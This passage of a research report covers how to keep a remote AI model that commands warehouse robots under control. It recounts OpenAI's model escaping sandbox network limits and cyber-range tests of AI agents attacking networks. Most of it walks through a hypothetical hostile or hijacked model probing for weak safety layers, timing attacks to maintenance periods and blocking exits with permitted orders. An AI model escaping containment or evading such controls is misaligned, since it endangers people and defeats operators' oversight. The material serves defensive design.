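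OpenAI also uses its own strongest models to attack the sandboxes continually. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists three kinds of weakness that these agents found: escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and communication between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. These findings support continual testing and show that hardening a virtual machine does not guarantee that it will contain an agent.

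The third change was a central system called the Control Room. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets a 35-second limit for stopping a model's output after a halt order. According to *OpenAI自曝模型突破网络限制，最强AI停训11天并升级安全防护* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the computers that run the models enforce the halt directly, so it doesn't depend on each research job having a working off switch. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models also stop producing output.

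The 35 seconds are counted from the halt order, so they leave out the time it takes to detect that a model has broken a rule. If monitoring again took 12 minutes to raise an alert, the whole response would take more than 12 minutes. A halt also can't undo what the model has already done, such as copying harmful code to another computer.

OpenAI accepts that even several layers of isolation can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay contained. The company has a great deal of money and some of the best AI tools for finding flaws, so caution seems warranted about any robot maker that promises more.

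#### What a robot operator can copy

A training run can continue without live internet access, although OpenAI says its stronger controls brought "great cost and delays". A remote model that controls robots needs its command channel, so the operator can't copy OpenAI's most important change, which was to remove live internet access.

A fleet operator can copy the other measures more easily by keeping the model's other connections closed, testing them continually and building a central stop that works even when the fleet manager has failed. The stop also has to act on the robots' side, because a robot moving at walking pace can cross most of a warehouse in 35 seconds without a halt.

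An operator should also avoid relying on someone else to shut a model down. US lawmakers have proposed bills that would require AI companies to be able to shut down dangerous models, and California's governor has ordered officials to promote the same idea. Stan reports that experts doubt how well this would work. Large models run across data centres in many countries, built so that no single failure takes them offline, and a company may not control all of them. A warehouse operator can block a model's orders without knowing where the model is running.

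### What AI changes for an attacker

Compared with the older cases, these results show changes in speed, patience, cost and scale. They matter to different degrees.

An attacker's speed matters most on a network that someone is monitoring. The water utility that caught CISA's testers cut off three computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes. If the two tests are at all comparable, an agent that needed 16 minutes to reach the control zone would have been stopped in the first two cases and would have reached it in the third. On an unmonitored network, an attack that takes eleven days has the same result as one that takes 16 minutes.

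Thomas stresses that agents are patient, since they don't have to eat or sleep. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin adds that they can explore a network and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off an alert. But state-backed groups have always been patient, and the intruders in Ukraine spent more than six months preparing. Agents' patience makes a bigger difference for targets that human attackers would not have spent six months on, such as a medium-sized warehouse.

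The cost of running AI agents in these tests has fallen a long way. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put a full run on one of its cyber ranges at about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, about $46 with the open-weight model GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these models finished the 32-step company attack, and DeepSeek's got less far than the others. But AISI found that the best open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, its developer can't monitor how they use it or cut off their access.

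Low cost lets an attacker try repeatedly. Suppose each attempt on a network has a 30% chance of success, which was Mythos Preview's rate on Cooling Tower. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. This assumes that nobody notices the failed attempts, about seven on average. If defenders have a 50% chance of catching each failure, and shut the attacker out permanently when they catch one, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is 0.3 ÷ (1 − 0.7 × 0.5), or about 46%.

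Real attempts aren't independent, because whatever stops an agent once may stop it every time. The calculation still shows why detection is more valuable when an agent can retry. It also shows the value of having no connection, because without a path to a machine, the chance of success over the network is zero however many times the agent tries.

#### Missing connections and physical switches

None of the published results shows an AI agent sending data between unconnected networks or turning a physical key. A one-way link has no hardware that could carry a command back, whether an AI or a person wrote it. If staff had turned the key switches at Petro Rabigh to the right position, the switches would have resisted an attempt by an agent or a person to load new code for the first time.

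OpenAI's experience fits this distinction. Its models got through software and settings that were supposed to block them, using a path that the network still had. Roughly the same thing happened in the Jeep, at Davis-Besse and in the Polish mobile network, where people had also believed a boundary was complete. An AI agent is likely to check many more of these forgotten paths than a human intruder would have time for, so a boundary that survived because nobody had looked at it closely now gives much less protection.

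An agent could also get past a physical barrier by persuading someone to plug in a cable or turn a key, so the barrier's protection depends on the people who can remove it. AISI and Frenos tested technical attacks and plans, so their results offer little evidence about this risk.

A company could also have an agent search its own site for paths to the robots, as OpenAI does with its sandboxes, and then close the paths it finds. It should take the robots out of service first, because the search could set a robot moving. Sabin notes that industrial equipment can react badly to unexpected traffic, so even a failed attack may interrupt a service. The same is probably true of some robots.

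### How defended networks might fare

The tests may overstate what agents can do in practice. AISI's ranges contain deliberate weaknesses and have no staff who respond to attacks, and agents face no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI says that for these reasons it can't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. It is building ranges with active monitoring and defenders who respond.

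Booz Allen's laboratory came closer to a real site because its security software flagged some of what the models did. But Pogorelec describes no defender who responded by cutting a model off. The water utility that CISA tested did have such defenders. A test of Booz Allen's agents against that utility's staff would give much better evidence about real networks than either test alone.

Reports of real attacks also support some optimism. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in November 2026 that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. According to CyberScoop, it said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This agrees with Pogorelec's account of the Booz Allen test and Dragos's account of the Mexican intrusion, in which the AI relied on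 known weaknesses.

Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, reports experts' view that AI also gives defenders new ways to protect industrial systems that have long been hard to secure. OpenAI expects models to do most security work before long. An owner has some advantages over an attacker, since it can give its own agent the network diagrams and let it search for weaknesses without hiding.

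This optimism depends on owners following the agencies' recommendations, and Dragos's assessments of its clients suggest that many don't. Sabin says industrial companies delay because they are short of staff and money, and because testing or upgrading a system could interrupt a service people need. The agency's judgement also covers only the attacks it had seen, which are less likely to include those by skilled intruders who leave few traces.

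For most robot operators, the more likely danger is an ordinary attacker who uses a rented or downloaded model to try factory-default passwords and exposed login pages at hundreds of sites. Changing those passwords and closing those pages would cost little and stop much of this activity. These measures would not have stopped OpenAI's September model, which was already running inside the company's own systems when it escaped.

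## Which controls would hold on a robot fleet

A hostile remote model would have a similar advantage on a robot fleet, because it would already have a working connection and permission to use it. Suppose a warehouse uses 200 mobile robots to carry crates between 40 stations. Each robot weighs up to 500 kilograms when loaded and drives at up to 1.5 metres a second. People pack orders at some stations and sometimes walk in the aisles. The warehouse rents a remote model from an outside provider. The model sends commands to a fleet manager on site, which passes them to the robots over Wi-Fi.

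Suppose the model is hostile, whether hijacked or misaligned, and sends whatever messages would do the most harm. The imaginary warehouse and its illustrative figures help show what the model could still do under each control.

### Credentials for each robot

The warehouse could divide the work among ten sessions of the model and give each a credential for only 20 robots. If one session turned hostile, the fleet manager would refuse its orders to the other 180. Robot makers differ in how well they support this. Sabouri notes that each of Boston Dynamics' Spot robots has its own cryptographic keys, whereas Unitree's robots have had credential flaws that affected whole fleets.

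If only the fleet manager checks credentials, an intruder who takes it over can command all 200 robots. In a stronger design, each session signs its orders and each robot verifies the signature. A compromised fleet manager could then block orders but couldn't forge new ones. Each robot would need a list of the sessions it may obey, and the model must not be able to edit that list.

Per-robot credentials don't stop a session from sending harmful orders to the 20 robots it is supposed to control. The EU Machinery Regulation, available from EUR-Lex (2026), requires remote-controlled machines to respond only to signals from the intended control units, but a hijacked model is still an intended control unit. Dividing the fleet probably also makes it somewhat less efficient, since a single planner can route all 200 robots around one another. If the warehouse gives one session the whole fleet for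 that reason, per-robot credentials offer no protection against that session. They would still stop a stranger from using one robot's stolen key to command the rest.

### A gateway that accepts only listed orders

A gateway could also check every message from the model. This small computer would compare each message with a list of permitted orders and drop everything else. NCSC recommends "known good" checks of this kind on both the structure of a message and the values in it. In this warehouse, an order might consist of a robot number from 1 to 200, one of four actions ("go to", "pick up", "put down" or "wait") and a station number from 1 to 40. That allows at most 32,000 different orders, none of which can install firmware, raise a speed limit or switch off a sensor.

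The protection disappears if an entry on the list is too permissive. A free-text field or an encoded file could carry almost anything, so NCSC advises operators to decode such content and check it. The map needs protection too. If the model could edit the file that defines where station 14 is, an order to go to station 14 could send a robot to the staff canteen.

The gateway also has to decrypt messages to check them, which makes it a valuable target. For high-risk sites, NCSC describes systems in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data before any software processes it. Otherwise, a malformed message might exploit a flaw in the inspection software.

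Continuous joint commands are much harder to filter than destinations. Suppose a robot has a six-joint arm, and the model sends a target angle for each joint ten times a second. If each joint has 1,000 distinguishable positions, one message can take 10¹⁸ forms. The gateway can still check that every angle is within range and that no joint moves too fast. But the same angles might place a lid on a box or swing a crate at head height, depending on what the arm is holding and who is nearby.

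To tell these apart, the gateway would need current information about the arm, its load and the room, and would have to finish each check before the next message arrived. The cloud-driven assembly arms in the first section leave only 20 to 30 milliseconds of each cycle for everything except the model. An operator with a choice should therefore have the model specify destinations and leave the movements to software on the robot. For tasks that need finer control from the model, the protection has to come from limits close to the arm, such as a cap on its force.

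#### Harmful sequences of permitted orders

Even a gateway that checks each order perfectly can miss harm caused by several orders together. Sending one robot to a station beside a fire exit is harmless, but if the model sends 60 robots there, they block the exit, even though the gateway approved every order. With 200 robots and 40 stations, there are 40²⁰⁰ ways to assign destinations, so nobody can review them all in advance.

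A gateway that keeps a record of earlier orders can apply rules to totals, such as allowing no more than three robots to head for the same station. These rules catch only the patterns an engineer has thought of. Some harm depends on facts that the orders don't contain. For example, an order to add a crate to a shelf looks the same whether the shelf is empty or close to its weight limit.

### Speed and zone limits on the robot

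A program on each robot can compare the robot's speed and position with stored limits and brake if the robot exceeds them. Like the geofence on DARPA's helicopter, this check still works if an intruder has taken over both the gateway and the fleet manager. The Machinery Regulation requires something similar of machines whose behaviour changes as they learn. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond a defined task and movement space, and nobody may change the settings in a way that could create a hazard.

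The speed limit is easier to protect than a zone limit, because the robot can measure how fast its wheels are turning. To enforce a zone limit, the robot has to estimate where it is. Many warehouse robots do this by comparing sensor readings with a map, which often comes from the fleet manager. An intruder who altered the map could move the forbidden area without touching the program that enforces it. Magnetic strips in the floor around the canteen would give the robot a second signal that doesn't depend on the map.

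The model also must not be able to change the limits. If it can change them through the command channel, they're only default settings. A separation kernel could protect the checking program from other software on the same computer.

A lower speed limit where people work makes the robots much less dangerous to them. A 500-kilogram robot has about 560 joules of kinetic energy at 1.5 metres a second but only about 60 at 0.5 metres a second. The lower limit also slows deliveries, so the warehouse would probably apply it only around the packing stations.

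### A safety controller and the value of a local stop

To protect a person in a permitted aisle, the robot has to detect the person and brake regardless of what the model orders. A separate safety controller with its own laser scanner can do this. The Machinery Regulation requires autonomous mobile machines to work in an enclosed, guarded zone, carry devices that detect people and obstacles, or both, depending on the risk. It also requires the machine's control system to perform its safety functions by itself, even when receiving remote orders.

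How far a robot travels before it stops depends on its speed *v*, the reaction time *t* and the deceleration *a*:

distance = *vt* + *v*² ÷ 2*a*

If the robot is moving at 1.5 metres a second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared, it travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, for a total of 1.05 metres. The table uses the same speed and braking but varies what triggers the stop.

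| What triggers the stop | Delay | Distance before braking | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety controller on the robot | 0.2 s | 0.3 m | 1.05 m |
| Timer that detects a lost signal | 1 s | 1.5 m | 2.25 m |
| Person who needs five seconds to reach a button | 5 s | 7.5 m | 8.25 m |
| Central halt | 35 s | 52.5 m | 53.25 m |

The 35 seconds match OpenAI's limit for halting a model's output. In this warehouse the result could be worse than the table shows, because a robot already on its way to station 14 would finish the trip.

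On a good connection, a well-behaved remote model could react almost as fast as the local safety controller. With the 250-millisecond delay that Google reported for *Gemini Robotics*, the robot would stop in about 1.13 metres. The local controller's main advantage is that it still works when the connection is bad or the model withholds the stop command.

The scanner has to detect people at a greater distance than the robot needs to stop. If a wet floor halved the braking force, the stopping distance would rise from 1.05 to 1.8 metres, and a scanner set for 1.2 metres would trigger too late. At 0.5 metres a second on a dry floor, the robot would need only 0.18 metres. Some robots shorten the scanner's warning distance when they slow down, and their safety controllers need to measure speed independently. If a controller relied on the fleet manager for the speed, a false reading could make the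 warning distance too short.

A scanner near the floor can also miss a load that sticks out at chest height, and no brake can stop a robot at full speed in time if someone steps out half a metre in front of it. The safety controller would prevent the 60 robots from hitting anyone on their way to the fire exit, but it wouldn't stop them from blocking it.

As at the Saudi petrochemical plant, a separate controller protects people only if an intruder cannot reprogram it from the computers they can reach.

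### Lost signals and emergency stops

A robot can also stop when it no longer receives a regular signal permitting it to continue. The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a set time. This requirement may not cover a robot directed by a remote model, because the regulation describes drivers and supervisors as people. The regulation has separate rules for autonomous mobile machines, which a remote supervisor may only start, stop or send to a safe position.

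The signal is useless against a hostile model if the model sends it, because the model can keep sending it alongside harmful orders. It is also useless if the fleet manager sends it, because the fleet manager would keep sending it as long as it was running. The warehouse needs a separate transmitter that the model can't reach.

Staff could then stop the whole fleet by switching that transmitter off. Red wall buttons wired directly into its power supply would let anyone in the building do this without using the network. With the one-second timer in the table, every robot would halt within about 2.25 metres. Each signal should carry a signature and a counter so that robots reject old copies.

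The drawback is that robots stop whenever the signal drops out. Where radio coverage is poor, managers may be tempted to lengthen the timer, but with a ten-second timer a robot would travel nearly 16 metres before the timer ran out. Someone outside could also halt the fleet by jamming the radio. For a warehouse, these stops are an expensive nuisance, but they are much safer than letting robots carry on unsupervised.

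Each robot should also have a hard-wired emergency stop, a button that cuts power to the motors through a circuit with no software in it. Neither the model nor an intruder with full control of the robot's computer can override it. The emergency stop on Ghost Robotics' Vision 60 lacked this protection, and a stranger could operate it through the robot's Wi-Fi. The robot also needs brakes that engage, usually by means of a spring, when the power is cut.

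An emergency stop button on a robot stops only that robot, and only if somebody can reach it safely. If 200 robots misbehaved at once, staff would have to chase them one by one. Under the Machinery Regulation, emergency stops must back up other protection rather than replace it, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. These rules don't apply to the driving of mobile machines, which have their own braking requirements, but they are still sensible for a warehouse robot.

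### A cap on how many robots may act at once

The controls so far mostly concern individual robots, but a cap on how many can move at once limits what the model can do with the whole fleet. If all 200 robots drove at full speed during a 35-second halt, they would cover a combined 10.5 kilometres. With a cap of 20, they would cover about one kilometre, and staff would have far fewer moving robots to deal with.

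A cap on how many robots can move at once only delays some kinds of harm. If each trip takes two minutes and 20 robots can move at a time, the model could park 60 robots in front of the fire exit within six minutes. OpenAI's monitoring took about twice that long to raise an alert in September. The warehouse might also need 120 robots in motion on a busy morning, and a cap that high would hardly restrict a hostile model.

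Caps on the number of robots in each area look more useful. For example, the warehouse could allow at most three robots near any exit and ten in any aisle. These limits hold however long the model keeps trying to exceed them, and they interfere little with normal work, which rarely requires 60 robots at one door.

A small separate program could enforce the cap by holding a fixed number of permits for each area. A robot would take a permit before entering and return it on leaving. Robots must refuse to enter without one, and the model must have no way to issue permits. If robots reported their own positions, a compromised robot could return its permit while still blocking the door, so a camera or floor sensor should confirm that it has gone. The program should also let robots leave an area at any time, or the cap might prevent staff from clearing an exit.

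A cap does little against harm that needs only one robot. The model could use a single permit to drive a robot at a person, and the safety controller would have to stop the robot.

### Why the layers have to be independent

Suppose the gateway, the zone check and the safety controller each fail 10% of the time, independently of one another. All three then fail together 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of the time, or 0.1%. If a shared cause also defeats all three 5% of the time, the chance that they all fail rises to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001, or about 5.1%, which is roughly 50 times higher. The 10% and 5% rates are hypothetical.

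A fourth layer with the same weakness would reduce the total only to about 5.0%, while halving the shared cause to 2.5% would reduce it to about 2.6%. An operator who already has three layers should look for what they have in common before adding another.

| What the layers might share | Layers it could defeat | Way to separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Map from the fleet manager | Station list, zone check and area caps | Floor markers and fixed sensors |
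| One administrator login | Every layer that staff can change over the network | Separate logins, and safety changes only at the robot |
| The robot maker's update service | Zone check and safety controller | A separate update process for the safety controller |
| Maintenance mode | Alarms, scanners and speed limits | Take the robot out of service first |

The calculation also treats failures as chance events, but a hostile model could wait until several layers are weak at once. NCSC warns that attackers could exploit maintenance periods, when staff may switch off some monitoring rules to avoid false alarms. A model that schedules the robots may well have access to the maintenance calendar. Average failure rates could therefore understate the risk from a model that waits.

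### Machines that need power to be safe

The warehouse robots' great advantage is that they can stop where they are. Sabouri rates recovery from a failure as trivial for wheeled robots, complex for four-legged ones and impossible for drones. A walking robot that loses power on a staircase falls down it, and a drone falls on whatever is below. A driverless van that stops suddenly in fast traffic may cause a collision.

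The Machinery Regulation allows for this to some extent. It does not require an emergency stop on a machine where one would not reduce the risk. An emergency stop must not create additional risks, and it may trigger protective movements before the machine stops. A network failure must not cause the machine to drop one of its own parts or anything it is holding.

These machines have to carry out a manoeuvre to stop safely. A walking robot can lower itself to the floor before its motors switch off, a drone can land if it has enough battery and a clear spot, and a van can pull over. The machine has to start the manoeuvre itself, without waiting for the network. Unlike a spring brake, the manoeuvre needs working sensors and software, so an intruder has more to attack in the last layer of protection.

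A hostile model could also move the machine to a place where no manoeuvre is safe, such as the air above a crowd, so zone limits matter more for drones and walking robots than for carts. A mixed fleet needs a central stop that triggers the right response in each machine, because cutting the power would be safe for only some of them.

### What rules and guidance require

Official rules and guidance already include many of these controls, but as of December 2026 few of the new requirements legally bind robot makers or warehouses.

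| Rule or guidance | Legal force | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Voluntary standard | New editions published in 2025 |
| IEC 62443 | Voluntary standards | Available, and recommended in the UK guidance |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Law for machinery sold in the EU | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Law for connected products sold in the EU | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, main date 11 December 2027 |
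| CISA's guidance on AI in industrial systems | Voluntary | Published on 3 December 2025 |
| UK guidance on industrial connectivity | Voluntary | Published in January 2026 |

#### International standards

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot itself and has clauses on emergency stops, speed monitoring, stopping distance, software-based limits on movement and a "single point of control" (ISO, 2025). Part 2 covers the finished robot cell or application. According to ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025*, the new edition of part 1 adds cybersecurity requirements, but only as they apply to industrial robot safety.

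The standard doesn't cover many of the machines discussed in earlier sections. It excludes consumer products, military and airborne robots, and service robots in places open to the public. Even in the warehouse, the standard fits robot arms better than carts, because driverless industrial trucks have their own standard, ISO 3691-4.

IEC 62443 is a family of standards for the security of industrial control systems. NCSC recommends its approach, which groups equipment with similar security needs into zones and connects the zones through controlled paths called conduits. In the warehouse, the AI model's connection would be one conduit with the gateway on it, and the loading-dock doors would be in a different zone from the robots. IEC 62443-4-1 covers how suppliers develop their products, so a buyer can use it to compare robot makers.

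#### European law

The most demanding of these requirements is in the Machinery Regulation, which requires that a machine's connection to any remote device not lead to a hazardous situation. Read literally, this means a robot has to stay safe even if the remote model is hostile. The regulation also requires control systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the circumstances and risks call for it. That seems to include a hijacking, but a model with bad goals of its own involves no third party. The rule on remote devices would cover both cases.

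The regulation, which replaces the older Machinery Directive, applies from 20 January 2027, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) and a 2026 document from the Northern Ireland Assembly. In January 2026, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) urged the European Commission to postpone the cybersecurity provisions until 11 December 2027, arguing that they were unclear and that the supporting standards were not due until late 2026. The complaint about timing is reasonable, because manufacturers can't easily redesign a robot within weeks of seeing a standard. But in the autumn the Swedish research institute RISE still gave January 2027 as the start date in *How the EU Machinery Regulation will affect your business* (2026).

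EU rules are also changing for AI that performs a safety function, such as a vision system that detects people. A regulation that came into force on 27 July 2026 exempts machinery from direct application of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. According to EUROGIP, the Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028. Until then, the general safety requirements still apply. A remote model that only chooses destinations, with a separate safety controller on each robot, would probably fall outside the AI requirements. The law would then restrict the model mainly by limiting which of its commands the robots may carry out.

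The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software with a data connection, including some of the remote data processing that products depend on, according to the Budapest Business Journal's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). It could therefore cover robot makers' cloud services, which contained several of the flaws described in the second section. The Act's main date of application is 11 December 2027, according to a European Commission document.

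Its reporting duties have already begun. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) reports that manufacturers must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw, and a full notification within 72 hours. The same deadlines apply to severe security incidents. A final report on an exploited flaw is due within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. A flaw that a researcher reports privately would probably not trigger these deadlines, because nobody is exploiting it. The reports will therefore be more useful for tracking attacks on robots than for estimating how many robots are vulnerable.

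#### Guidance for operators

ASD's ACSC (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, announced the UK guidance on 15 January 2026. The guidance describes its principles as goals, not minimum requirements. Besides order filtering, it recommends separating duties so that no single system controls every part of a critical function. In the warehouse, the model would choose destinations, another program would hold the area permits, and a third would record events. NCSC also advises operators to plan how to cut off one affected service without disconnecting others. For instance, if the maker's remote-support account were compromised, the warehouse could close that connection and keep the robots working.

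CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to be able to fall back on ordinary automation or manual control when an AI system fails. For the warehouse, the fallback could be a simple program that sends robots along fixed routes, slower than the model but good enough to finish urgent orders. Without a fallback, managers would be under pressure to reconnect a model they no longer trusted. CISA also recommends that logs identify the AI separately from human users and other machines, so that investigators can tell which of them issued a command.

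CISA's advice to limit AI's active control without a person in the loop is harder to follow. If each of the 200 robots received an order every two minutes, a person would have to approve 100 orders a minute, or one every 0.6 seconds, which is too fast to judge them properly. CISA also suggests bringing in a person at safety thresholds or changes of state. The warehouse could let ordinary trips proceed automatically and require approval for any order that would send a robot into a new zone or exceed an area cap. The gateway or permit program would have to decide which trips need approval, because a hostile model would label every trip as ordinary.
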